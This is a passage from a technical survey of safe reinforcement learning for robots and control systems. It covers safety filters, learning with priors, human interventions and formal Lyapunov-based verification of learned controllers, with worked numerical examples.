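Oh and colleagues prove that the highest achievable return is the same with a perfect safety filter as under the safety limits themselves. A perfect filter passes every action that is certain to keep the machine in the largest invariant set, and replaces every other action with one that is. It leaves safe policies unchanged, so a learner behind the filter can still achieve the return of any safe policy. It turns every other policy into a safe one, so the learner cannot achieve a higher return than the best safe policy.

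The halving rule is not perfect in this sense. If the reward is highest at x = 0.93, the machine cannot stay there, because the rule forces it to back away with u = −0.15. The reachability filter would let it stay. The theorem also doesn't bound the number of trials the learner needs.

Oh and colleagues studied learning speed on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a simulated car. Their most reliable filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the car stopped safely. With this filter, there were no violations in any of the five training runs per task. A second filter, which used a neural network to approximate V, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) or an unfiltered learner.

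In one task, the car earned reward for driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. The unfiltered learner kept hitting the wall as it tried to go faster. The simulating filter prevented these collisions, and the learner improved much faster and reached a higher final return. In the other task, the car had to reach a goal among pillars, and the filter made little difference to learning speed. Oh and colleagues suggest that the direct route was often safe, so the filter had less useless exploration to prevent.

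### Training a drone with and without a filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues separated the effects of filtering in more detail. They trained a standard algorithm, PPO, to fly a simulated Crazyflie drone along a figure of eight in five seconds, with 50 actions per second. The drone had 12 state variables, and its position limits were 5% tighter than the figure, so it could not follow the path exactly. A predictive filter planned 20 steps ahead. They changed training in three ways:

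- the filter corrected the actions during training;
- the learner lost α·‖u_L − u‖² of reward for each correction;
- each episode started from a state for which the filter could find a plan.

The table compares learners trained with all three changes to learners trained without a filter, some of which received a fixed penalty for violations. The highest possible return was 250.

| | No filter, no penalty | No filter, penalty 0.1 | Filter, α = 0.1 | Filter, α = 1 | Filter, α = 10 |
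|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps with a violation | 82.8% | 67.0% | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| Return, flown with the filter | 200.2 | 210.3 | 212.6 | 214.1 | 210.7 |
| Return, flown without the filter | 222.1 | 222.2 | 11.2 | 31.2 | 210.7 |
| Computing time per training step | 2.3 ms | 2.8 ms | 14.6 ms | 11.6 ms | 13.5 ms |

Filtering almost eliminated violations during training. The remaining violations, 0.22% of steps or about one step in every two flights, occurred because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a plan. The differences in return with the filter are small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviation of about 14).

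The filter reduced the number of steps needed. Learners with filtered actions and safe starts reached 80% of their final return in a tenth of the steps that standard training took, and a return of 200 in 40% of the steps. But each step took about five times as long to compute, so these learners needed half as much computing time to reach 80% of their final return and twice as much to reach a return of 200. On a real drone, the number of steps matters more than computing time, because each step lasts 20 milliseconds however quickly the computer finishes.

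The researchers also flew a real Crazyflie with policies trained in a more realistic simulator. With α = 1, the average return was 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for a policy trained without filter or penalty and 312 for one trained with a penalty of 1 for violations. The penalty alone therefore gave most of the improvement, but without the filter the simulated drone violated its limits in 14% of training steps, compared with 6% with the filter.

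The filter on the real drone did not meet the conditions for a guarantee because its bound on model error was lower than the largest error in the recorded flights, 0.127. There were many outliers, so the researchers set the bound at 0.052, the mean error plus three standard deviations. A bound of 0.127 would have further shrunk the region in which the filter let the drone operate.

### Why the filter has to stay

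The third row of the table shows that a policy trained behind a filter can fail badly without it. With α = 0.1, the return fell from 212.6 to 11.2 when the researchers removed the filter.

In the wall example, at x = 0.8 without disturbance, the filter turns proposals of 1, 5 and 50 into the same action, u = 1. All three lead to x = 0.9 and earn the same reward, so training does not favor 1 over the others. If the learner settles on proposing 5 and someone removes the filter, the machine moves to x = 1.3, through the wall, an outcome that never occurred in training.

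Penalizing corrections distinguishes these proposals. With α = 1, the penalty is (5 − 1)² = 16 for proposing 5 and zero for proposing 1. On the drone, α = 10 was enough to keep the average return the same without the filter. But the standard deviation of the return rose from 14 to 50, and every policy in the comparison violated the limits when it flew unfiltered.

Adding a filter only after training also causes problems. The policy may repeatedly choose actions that would cross a limit, and the filter's corrections then make the motion jerky. The drone's motor commands changed about twice as fast under the policy trained without a filter or penalty as under the filtered one with α = 1. The theorem of Oh and colleagues applies only if the same filter runs in training and in use, so in practice the filter becomes a permanent part of the controller.

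### Air hockey close to the limits

Some filters slow learning because they alter actions that were already safe. ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") had this problem. It reshapes every action with a few matrix operations, so that motion towards a limit fades out as the machine approaches it. It needs formulas for the limits and a model of the machine's motion that is linear in the action.

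For each limit k(s) ≤ 0, ATACOM tracks the remaining distance μ = −k(s). If the action is simply the velocity towards a single limit, the method multiplies it by

a/√(1 + a²), where a = exp(βμ) − 1.

With β = 4, this factor is 44% at a distance of 0.1 and 4% at a distance of 0.01. The original method applies it in both directions, so a robot 0.01 from a limit also moves away at only 4% of the requested speed. The robot therefore stays near the boundary for a long time and explores little else.

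In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) switch off each limit that the proposed action moves away from, so that the system can retreat at full speed. A barrier filter already allows this, because moving away from a limit never violates its condition.

In the hardest simulated task, a KUKA robot arm had to shoot an air-hockey puck into the opponent's goal while staying within its joint limits and clear of the table. Over 15 random seeds, the directional version learned faster than the original, scored more often and hit the puck harder. Without a filter, the learner could not learn this task at all, so here the limits helped by ruling out useless motions.

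The directional version has the same guarantee as the original, but only if the model and the limits are exact. The arm model left out the motor torques and the low-level controller that turns velocity commands into torques. These omissions caused small violations as the arm moved faster. The directional version also caused more violations than the original in the first training epochs, when it allowed more movement, although the totals stayed close to zero. Magliano and colleagues have not tested it on a real robot yet.

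The method can also learn the limits from data, but then the filter initially has none to enforce. In a simpler, planar version of air hockey, removing an unprotected warm-up phase and fixing the safety margin made learning faster and safer.

### The data behind "almost zero" violations

A filter can also learn its model of the machine from recorded data. Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, use a GP for this and claim "almost zero safety violation". Their filter limits a safety index, in its simplest form

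φ = d_min − d − k·ḋ,

where d is the distance to an obstacle, d_min the smallest distance allowed and ḋ the rate at which the distance grows. Keeping φ at or below zero means that the robot may approach at a speed of at most (d − d_min)/k. With k = 2.54, a robot half a metre outside the minimum distance may approach at about 0.2 metres per second.

Since the true next state is unknown, the filter limits an upper bound on φ:

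φ(predicted next state) + L_φ·β·σ,

where L_φ is a Lipschitz constant of φ, and β·σ is the width of the GP's confidence band. With a calibrated GP, the filter keeps φ from rising above zero with high probability. As with the bound on w, a wider band costs territory.

The filter also needs at least one permitted action in every state. To guarantee this, Zhao and colleagues place a grid over the states and find, for each grid point, an action that pushes the robot away from the obstacle strongly enough. They then check that the grid is fine enough to cover the states in between, and choose k accordingly. For a simulated arm with two joints and four state variables, this took 2,516 samples. In their test, every sampled state had a safe action when k was 2.54, but many states had none when k was 0.1.

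The number of samples was this low because the joints could move at no more than 0.1 radians per second. At the same grid spacing, allowing ten times the speed would require over thirty times as many samples, and fitting the GP would take more than 27,000 times as long. On a real arm, someone would also have to put the robot into each of these states, including those where it is moving towards the wall.

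For larger Safety Gym tasks, Zhao and colleagues replaced the GP with a deep approximation, knowing that the guarantee would no longer hold. The table shows results at the end of training, relative to unfiltered PPO.

| | Reaching a goal: reward | Reaching a goal: cost rate | Pushing a box: reward | Pushing a box: cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 108% | 79% | 101% | 35% |
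| CPO | 102% | 44% | 99% | 26% |
| PPO with an older learned filter | 100% | 103% | 101% | 107% |
| PPO with the safety-index filter | 94% | 0.97% | 88% | 0.06% |

The safety-index filter reduced cost by at least 99% in both tasks and reduced reward by 6 to 12%. The older filter was ineffective, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its unrealistic assumption that costs are linear and to its neural network having no error bound. The multiplier method and CPO still incurred substantial costs, although both had a cost limit of zero.

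These figures exclude data collection. The model was trained on the first million steps of an ordinary PPO learner, about two and a half hours of running time, collected without a filter. If that learner incurred costs at the rate shown for PPO in the goal task, those steps incurred as much total cost as about 100 million filtered steps.

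## Moving the dangerous learning off the real machine

Many safe-learning methods, like the safety-index filter, need a data set or a safe policy before they can protect the machine. Designers can get these from a simulator, recordings, demonstrations, or a person who takes over when the robot gets into trouble. This reduces dangerous trials on the real machine, but the safety claim then depends on how closely the simulator matches the machine, what the recordings cover, or how attentive the person is.

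### Simulators with randomised physics

A policy can crash a simulated car repeatedly without breaking anything, but the simulator never matches the real car exactly. Domain randomisation trains the policy on many versions of the simulator with slightly different physics, so that it has to cope with all of them. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of the pole and the strength of the motor in a simulated cart-pole.

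To make the resulting policy cautious, they used a method called SPiDR, which adds a penalty to the cost wherever the versions predict different next states. Suppose a car's maximum deceleration ranges from 6 to 9 metres per second squared across the versions. After a tenth of a second of full braking, their speeds differ by up to 0.3 metres per second, but if the car coasts, they do not differ. Full braking therefore carries a penalty, and the policy learns to approach a wall slowly enough that it doesn't need to brake that hard.

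A safety claim based on a simulator requires a known bound on the difference between the real and simulated next states, for every state and action. Randomising the simulator covers only the differences that somebody thought to vary. In one simulated test, Wendl and colleagues trained a race-car policy on a simple model that leaves out the interaction between tyres and ground, so the car cannot skid whatever the model's parameter values. They then tested the policy on a model that includes this interaction, to imitate the step from simulation to reality.

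### Recordings and what they leave out

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data alone. A model fitted to that data is unreliable in situations the data doesn't cover, so Wendl and colleagues penalised both reward and cost wherever the model was uncertain. This kept the policy close to the recorded data.

The safety claim now depends on which situations the data cover. A log of careful driving gives little information about where the danger begins, and finding that boundary from a log requires one that includes accidents. Either the machine has already suffered some damage, or the policy has to stay well away from limits whose exact position is unknown.

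Offline-to-online learning starts from such a policy and continues on the machine. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard algorithms often get much worse at this stage, because exploration leads them to states missing from the recordings.

### SOOPER: a cautious policy in reserve

SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, keeps the cautious policy available throughout learning. This prior policy can come from a simulator or from recordings and may perform poorly, as long as it is safe. The learner explores with a new policy, and the prior takes over when the cost limit d is at risk. Before each action u in state x at step t, SOOPER computes

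Φ = cost so far + γᵗ·Q(x, u),

where Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action u and following the prior from then on. All costs are discounted by γ per step. If Φ is below d, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise the prior chooses the action. Q uses the mean of the learned dynamics model and adds λ times the model's uncertainty to the cost of every step.

Suppose the limit is 10, the trial has accumulated a cost of 4 so far, and there is no discounting. The model predicts a further cost of 3 if the learner takes its proposed action and then hands over to the prior, and the uncertainty adds 4. The sum is 11, so the prior acts instead. After a few more trials, the uncertainty adds only 2, so the sum is 9 and the learner may take the same action.

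This rule works because the learner acts only if it could hand over control immediately afterwards and still expect to stay within the limit. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost is at most d in every trial. As in other constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), this guarantee limits only the average cost.

The learner searches for its new policy inside the learned model. A trial in the model ends as soon as the prior would take over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior would still earn. It therefore learns to avoid handovers whenever it can safely earn more on its own. This addresses a problem with safety filters, which is that a policy can keep proposing actions that the filter has to correct. In simulation, the number of handovers fell during training. When Wendl and colleagues stopped ending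 trials early, costs on the cart-pole and race-car tasks stayed high.

SOOPER also adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward, so it explores and pursues the task at the same time. This allows a bound on regret, whereas ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy. Over N trials, SOOPER's regret grows at most in proportion to

Γ^(7/2)·√N,

where Γ measures how much the data can reveal about the dynamics. The average loss per trial is certain to shrink to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. Doubling Γ multiplies the bound by 11.

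SOOPER's theorems make the same assumptions about noise and dynamics as ActSafe's, plus two strong assumptions about the prior policy. The prior must meet the cost limit under every model the designer initially considers possible, and from every state it must incur no more cost than the best safe policy. A prior trained for gentle driving must therefore also be good at recovering after the learner has driven the car into an awkward position.

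The penalty in the theorem is far too large for practical use. It sets

λ = C·γ/(1 − γ)·(1 + √d_x)·β/σ_w,

where d_x is the number of state variables, β the width of the confidence band, σ_w the noise, and C the larger of the highest cost per step and a constant of the kernel. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 5, σ_w = 0.1 and C = 1, λ is 14,850. An uncertainty of just 0.001 at every step then adds 1,485 to Q, although no trial can cost more than 100. With a limit of 10, the prior would have to stay in control until the uncertainty fell below seven millionths per step. In the experiments, an ensemble of neural networks estimates the uncertainty, and λ is a setting to adjust. On the cart-pole, larger values kept the cost within the limit more reliably, while smaller ones earned more reward.

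### What SOOPER achieved

Wendl and colleagues trained priors under altered dynamics for five simulated tasks, then continued learning under the true dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five and earned at least as much reward as every other method that also stayed within the limit. These costs are averages over batches of 128 trials, so an occasional very bad trial could go unnoticed. SOOPER also stayed within its limits when random disturbances changed each action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the theorem does not cover this kind of noise.

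The prior made learning faster as well as safer. In a navigation task, Wendl and colleagues made the target harder to find by halving its size. Learners that started from scratch did not succeed within 200 trials, even with the prior as a backup. SOOPER succeeded when its new policy started as a copy of the prior. A learner that started from the same copy and used a simple braking manoeuvre as its backup also stayed safe, but learned more slowly.

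The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car and a cost that depended on the kinetic energy at impact, as in the test of SBSRL. There were three tyre obstacles, and the prior came from a physics-based simulator. Over five random seeds, SOOPER ended with about twice the prior's reward and stayed within its average cost limit throughout. SOOPER also improved safely on a prior trained on 25,000 recorded steps, roughly ten minutes of real driving. But the simulator-trained policy had driven the car for those recordings, so this version depended on the simulator too.

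### Learning from examples of failure

A learner can also use recorded failures to recognise danger. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained two policies. A task policy pursues the reward, and a recovery policy takes over when a violation seems likely. A safety critic, trained beforehand on examples of violations, estimates the risk of each proposed action:

Q_risk(x, u) = c + (1 − c)·γ_risk·E[Q_risk(x′, u′)],

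where c is 1 if state x violates the limit and 0 otherwise, and x′ and u′ are the next state and action. If Q_risk exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. A person can supervise the collection of the examples, which do not have to show the task itself. The critic and the recovery policy keep learning during the trials.

With γ_risk = 1, the critic estimates the probability of a future violation. A smaller value makes it underestimate the risk of distant accidents. Suppose a car that chooses an action every tenth of a second is travelling at 20 metres per second, 26 metres from a wall, and needs 25 metres to stop. If it keeps its speed for one more step, it will hit the wall about 21 steps from now, even if it then brakes as hard as it can. With γ_risk = 0.9, the critic's value for this certain collision is 0.9²¹, or about 0.11, so a threshold of 0.3 would allow the action.

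When a correction replaces the task policy's proposed action, the policy is trained as if its own action had produced the result. Otherwise it would never learn to associate the proposed action with what followed, and might keep proposing it indefinitely.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. They report that it traded off successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on the robot. This measure can improve through more successes or fewer violations, so it does not show how many collisions remained. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) contrasts this approach with one that learns from past successes and requires the robot to always be able to return to states from which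 it has already completed the task. The second approach has a smaller safe set but offers strong guarantees if the dynamics are known.

Li and colleagues applied recovery policies to robots that already have a policy learned from demonstrations. They recorded separate demonstrations of the task, of failures and of recoveries. Their critic uses a learned model to predict only a few steps ahead, and both the critic and the recovery policy stay fixed once the robot starts learning. On three tasks with a Franka arm, including pushing fragile objects near a wall, failures that required a person to step in fell by 73.1%, and performance improved by 11.3% on average. The 73.1% figure doesn't count the failures in the demonstrations. Their theorem is about how much the corrections help learning, and it simply assumes that the recovery policy almost always finds a safe action.

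### A person who takes over

The most successful recent systems for learning directly on robot arms rely on a human operator. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced one such system, HIL-SERL, in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. The operator watches the robot and can take control at any moment with a 3D mouse. The learner stores the operator's corrections with the initial demonstrations and draws half of every training batch from that store.

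An operator's corrections prevent accidents and speed up learning, because the robot spends less time stuck. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), the operator of a mobile robot controlled roughly 15 to 20% of the recorded steps early in training and 0 to 3% near the end. The operator was told to step in when failure was imminent but still avoidable, for example when the gripper began to open while out of line with the plate. The operator therefore has to judge by eye when a failure is about to become unavoidable.

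The operator's reaction time limits what this can achieve. If an operator needs half a second to react, a robot that takes 50 actions a second will take 25 before the operator can intervene, and an arm moving at 20 centimetres per second will travel 10 centimetres. That delay may be acceptable for a slow insertion, but not for a fast swing.

Researchers also disagree about how much the operator should help the robot. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of interventions strongly affects how well learning converges. In its protocol, the operator completes the first three to five trials entirely, though the paper acknowledges that nobody can follow this strictly. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success early in training, because the learner then overestimates how well it is doing.

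Operators also get tired, and their time is expensive. *UniIntervene* (2026) automates some of the interventions. On five tasks with a real arm, it needed 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL and improved average success by 8.6%. Each task had 20 test episodes, so the improvement is fewer than ten extra successes in 100. *UniIntervene++* (2026), the successor to *UniIntervene*, keeps a human override as a separate layer of safety.

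### Minutes of learning on real robots

AutoSERL, the system in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), replaces the operator's corrections with fixed rules. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) froze a vision-language-action model, a large network pretrained to turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, and trained a small network to refine the model's actions.

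| | HIL-SERL | AutoSERL | RL Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input before learning | 20–30 demonstrations per task | 1 demonstration per task | pretrained model, 1–10 hours of demonstrations per task |
| Learning on the robot | 1–2.5 hours for most tasks, 6 for a timing belt | 8 minutes for plugs, 25–35 for hanging objects | 15 minutes to 5 hours, without resets |
| Success afterwards | 100% on every task | 50 of 50 trials on each of these tasks | from 20% to 65% on a screw task |
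| Person's role during training | corrects the robot | labels successes | labels successes, corrects, decides when learning takes over |
| Built-in safeguard | compliant arm with limited commands | rules that return the arm to the demonstrated path | penalty for departing from the pretrained model's actions |

These learning times are impressive for robots working from camera images. Imitation learning with the same amount of human data succeeded only 49.7% of the time on average on the HIL-SERL tasks. With 20 demonstrations and the same training time, AutoSERL's predecessor, SERL, failed all 50 trials on three of the five plug and hanging tasks.

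The learning algorithm does not guarantee any of this safety. For tasks that involve contact, Luo and colleagues used an impedance controller, which pulls the arm toward the position the policy commands as a spring would. Limiting the distance between the commanded and actual positions limits the spring force. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of one centimetre, for example, that force is at most 10 newtons, whatever position the policy commands. In faster tasks, such as flipping an object in a pan, the policy commanded forces directly.

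In AutoSERL, safety comes from a path that a person demonstrated at a safe distance from obstacles. If the gripper is more than 2 centimetres from the relevant part of this path, the system moves it back, unless that would mean going backwards. If the arm gets stuck near the object, it returns to a recovery point that the researchers chose beforehand and replays part of the demonstration. In the experiments with a fixed starting position, all these interventions stopped after the first successful trial that needed fewer than ten of them, and the robot then explored without this protection.

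For RL Token, Xu and colleagues train the small network to minimise

−Q(x, a) + β·‖a − a_ref‖²,

where Q is the estimated future reward, a is a short sequence of actions, a_ref is the pretrained model's proposal, and β sets how closely to follow it. This discourages wild movements but does not rule them out. The learner also handles only the hardest 5 to 20 seconds of each task, such as inserting the plug, and the pretrained model does the rest.

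Confining the robot's movements to a box that keeps the arm away from the table also saves data, because the learner has fewer useless movements to try. When Xu and colleagues ran HIL-SERL on their Ethernet task, it failed to learn. They attribute this partly to the lack of such a box and partly to a control rate of 50 actions per second instead of 10.

### Counting all the data

The training times above leave out much of the data the learners used. For HIL-SERL, the omission is small. If each demonstration takes ten seconds, 30 of them add five minutes, and collecting examples to train the success detector adds about five more. For RL Token, counting the demonstrations raises the total per task from between 15 minutes and 5 hours to between 1¼ and 15 hours. That total still excludes the data used to pretrain the model. Xu and colleagues write that such models learn from tens of thousands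 of hours of demonstrations, though one pretrained model can be used for many tasks.

Elapsed time is another measure of efficiency. On the Ethernet task, RL Token overtook the pretrained model after 5 minutes of data from the critical phase, but the experiment had taken about 40 minutes by that point. Counting episodes per robot can also make learning with several robots look more efficient than it is. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each robot needed fewer episodes as the number of robots rose from two to eight, but with four times as many robots, the total number of episodes falls only if each robot needs less than a quarter as many as before.

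Simulated steps should be counted too, since SOOPER could not have improved its race-car policy so safely without the simulator. In one of its purely simulated tests, the prior came from 2 million recorded steps. But a simulated step causes no wear or injuries, so adding simulated and real steps together would hide how much of both the simulator avoids. Separate counts for simulated steps, recorded steps, human-controlled steps and the robot's own trials show what a method needs and who or what bears the risk.

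By that standard, PILCO's 17.5 seconds of learning on the cart remain remarkable, because it had no demonstrations and no simulator. But its policy used four measured state variables rather than camera images.

The time real trials take also limits how well researchers can compare methods. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) reports a single training run for each task and method, because each run takes hours of robot time. The same operator supervised every run and knew which method was learning, so a difference between methods could partly reflect how the operator intervened. In the mobile-robot study, the operator did not know which method was running, which removes that source of bias without adding robot time.

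## Proving that a learned controller is safe over a region

Each trial on a robot arm tests a controller from a single starting state, so even if every trial succeeds, the states between the ones tried remain untested. A proof of safety has to cover every state in a continuous region and all dynamics that the model still allows, but it needs no trials on the machine beyond those that provide data for the model.

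### What the proof has to show

Most proofs use a certificate, a function of the state that turns a question about the whole future into a condition on what happens next. One kind is the barrier function h that some safety filters use to keep the machine inside a region. A filter checks that h will not fall too fast only at the machine's current state, whereas a proof has to establish this beforehand for all states in the region.

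For the car whose brakes can slow it by 6 to 9 metres per second squared, the proof takes only a few lines. Let h = D − v²/12, the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance with the weakest brakes. Under full braking at a rate b, D shrinks by v per second and v²/12 shrinks by v·b/6 per second, so h changes at the rate

v·(b/6 − 1).

This is never negative if b is at least 6, so full braking keeps h from falling at every speed, distance and braking strength in the range.

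A Lyapunov function V also shows that the machine reaches its goal. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and has to fall at every step:

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x).

If this holds at every state with V(x) ≤ c except the goal, a machine that starts in one of these states stays among them and converges to the goal. These states then form a region of attraction.

As a small example, let x be how far a pole leans. Without control, the lean grows by 20% per step. The motor pushes back with u = −0.5x, but never harder than 0.2, so

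x′ = 1.2x + u.

The Lyapunov function here is V = |x|, the size of the lean x. For leans of up to 0.4 in either direction, the next lean is 0.7x, so V shrinks. Beyond 0.4 the motor is at its limit, and the next lean for positive x is 1.2x − 0.2, which is smaller than x only when x is below 1. The same holds for negative leans by symmetry, so the region of attraction is every lean below 1 in either direction.

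If the uncontrolled growth could be anywhere between 10% and 30%, a proof of convergence has to assume 30% and holds only for leans below 0.67. Once data have lowered the upper end of the range to 25%, the proof holds for leans up to 0.8.

### Growing the region from data

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, built a learning algorithm on this principle. Their system has no random disturbances, only measurement noise, and a calibrated Gaussian process (GP) predicts the next state with mean m and uncertainty σ. Since a computer cannot test infinitely many states, the algorithm tests a grid, chosen so that every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. At each grid point x with V(x) ≤ c, it requires

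V(m(x, u)) + L_V·β·σ(x, u) < V(x) − L_Δ·τ, where u = π(x).

The term with σ allows for the most harmful dynamics in the confidence band. The term with τ allows for the states between grid points, using

L_Δ = L_V·L_f·(1 + L_π) + L_V,

where L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the Lyapunov function, the dynamics and the policy. Moving x by τ changes the action by at most L_π·τ, the next state by at most L_f·(1 + L_π)·τ, and its value under V by at most L_V times that. V(x) itself changes by at most L_V·τ.

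In the example with the pole, if the growth of 20% is known exactly, L_Δ is 1 · 1.2 · 1.5 + 1 = 2.8. With τ = 0.01, V must fall by more than 0.028 at every grid point. It does so for leans between 0.093 and 0.86. Between 0.86 and 1 the pole is still safe, but the grid is too coarse to prove it. The test also fails close to the goal, because V is already near its minimum and can fall only slightly. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore assume a starting policy that is known to stabilise the machine near the goal, and their theory treats the states that policy covers as having passed the test.

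The practical version of the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Adjust the policy to reduce the predicted cost, with a penalty where V might not fall by enough.
2. Find the largest c for which every grid point with V(x) ≤ c passes the test.
3. List the state-action pairs from which the next state is sure to stay in that region.
4. Choose the most uncertain of these pairs, drive the machine there with the current policy, and try the action.
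5. Add the measurement to the GP.

If an update makes the region smaller, the learner can return to the previous policy, whose proof still holds.

Finding V is difficult in general. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the policy's expected future cost as V. If every step before the system reaches the goal has a positive cost, the remaining cost falls with each step, as a Lyapunov function requires. They compute this cost with an approximate model, so it is only a candidate until the grid test confirms it.

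They tested the algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it back up once it tilted past a certain angle. The prior model assumed too small a mass and no friction, so the starting policy pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small region. The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true one. The policy also controlled the pendulum much better, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

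This run had a weaker guarantee than the theorem offers. The theorem's confidence bands were too wide for fast learning, so the researchers set β to 2. A region of attraction requires the decrease to hold at all its states together, but with this setting, as the researchers acknowledge, it holds with high probability only at each state separately.

The theorem for the idealised algorithm covers the whole region. It also guarantees that the learner eventually explores at least as much as one that already knows the next value of V to within ε in the safe set. The number of measurements this requires grows with the number of grid pairs the learner can reach. With two state variables, 10,000 pairs, noise of 0.1, L_V = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound exceeds 3 million measurements. The practical algorithm does not have this exploration guarantee.

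### What a grid costs

The size of the grid limits the method more than the number of trials does. With a spacing of 0.01, a region that is one unit wide in every direction needs 100 points per state variable:

| State variables | Example | Grid points | Time at a billion points per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | pendulum | 10⁴ | 0.00001 seconds |
| 4 | cart and pole | 10⁸ | 0.1 seconds |
| 12 | quadrotor | 10²⁴ | 32 million years |

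The same spacing also gives a weaker test in more dimensions. Berkenkamp and colleagues measure distance by adding up the differences in all variables, so the middle of a grid cell is 0.01 from the nearest point with two variables, but 0.06 away with a quadrotor's twelve. Keeping τ at 0.01 for the quadrotor would require 600 points per variable, or about 2 × 10³³ in total.

Neural networks make this worse because the usual estimates of their Lipschitz constants are far too high. If the estimate for the pole's policy were 50 instead of 0.5, L_Δ would be about 62. V falls by at most 0.12 in this example, so even the point where it falls most would pass only if τ were below 0.002.

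Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using a fine grid only where necessary. They also note that the check need not run in real time, because the machine can keep using the last certified policy while the computer works on the next one.

### Checking whole boxes instead of points

Verification tools for neural networks use the network's formula instead of a single bound on its slope. In a common type of network, each neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. The whole network is linear over any region of inputs where the same neurons output zero.

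Each ReLU neuron in a network is either active or inactive, so a network with n of them can have up to 2ⁿ cases to check, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. But the paper's algorithm could often ignore most of the neurons. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLU neurons. One property was that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Such a property concerns a single output, while a proof that the aircraft never collide would also have to include how they move afterwards.

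*Reluplex* belongs to a family of solvers that search for a counterexample, here a state where V does not decrease. If the solver proves that none exists, the certificate is valid. dReal, a general-purpose solver of this kind, also handles curved functions such as sines, but it slows down as the number of variables grows.

The tool α,β-CROWN bounds the formula over a whole box of states at once. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to use it for controllers. In the example with the pole, the policy for positive leans is a network with one ReLU neuron, and V falls in one step by

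F(x) = 0.3x − 0.5·max(0, x − 0.4).

The task is to prove that F is positive for every lean from 0.1 to 0.9. The crudest method bounds the two terms of F separately. The first term is at least 0.03 and the second, which is subtracted from it, is at most 0.25, so F is at least −0.22. This bound is too loose to show that F is positive, even though the true minimum of F is 0.02.

Branch and bound splits an undecided box in two and tests each part. Here it ends with seven intervals that all pass. They are 0.2 wide below a lean of 0.5 and narrow to 0.05 near 0.9, where F is smallest. The grid test would need more than 50 points for the same range.

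α,β-CROWN uses tighter bounds, which keep track of how the terms depend on x. Between 0.1 and 0.9, the ReLU term max(0, x − 0.4) never rises above the straight line 0.625·(x − 0.1). Therefore

F(x) ≥ 0.3x − 0.3125·(x − 0.1) = 0.03125 − 0.0125x,

which is at least 0.02 over the whole range, and no cut is necessary. In larger networks the straight lines fit less well and the tool has to cut boxes after all, but it can process tens of thousands of them in parallel on a graphics processor. The number of boxes can still grow exponentially. Cutting each of a quadrotor's 12 variables in half just once produces 4,096.

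Before dividing the region into boxes, the tool looks for a counterexample by running gradient descent on F from many starting points. It can therefore end with a proof, a counterexample, or no decision if time runs out. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar procedure that computes a lower and an upper bound for each box, so it can stop as soon as one box is certain to contain a violation.

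A region of attraction is rarely a box, so Li and colleagues rewrite the condition to apply to a box around the region. Every state in the box must either lie outside the region or have a next state that stays in the box and has a lower V. In continuous time, they also exclude a small neighbourhood of the goal, so the proof shows that the machine gets close to the goal and stays there.

The tool can treat uncertain dynamics as additional inputs. If the growth of the pole's lean is between 10% and 30%, the tool checks every combination of lean and growth, which adds a dimension to the region it must split up. For disturbances that change from step to step, Li and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the machine stays within a region around the goal but may not settle at the goal itself. Suppose V shrinks by at least 10% per step without a disturbance, and a disturbance can add at most 0.02.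 The two effects balance at V = 0.2, so the region V ≤ 0.2 is invariant, as is a larger one where the same condition holds.

### Certificates for noisy systems

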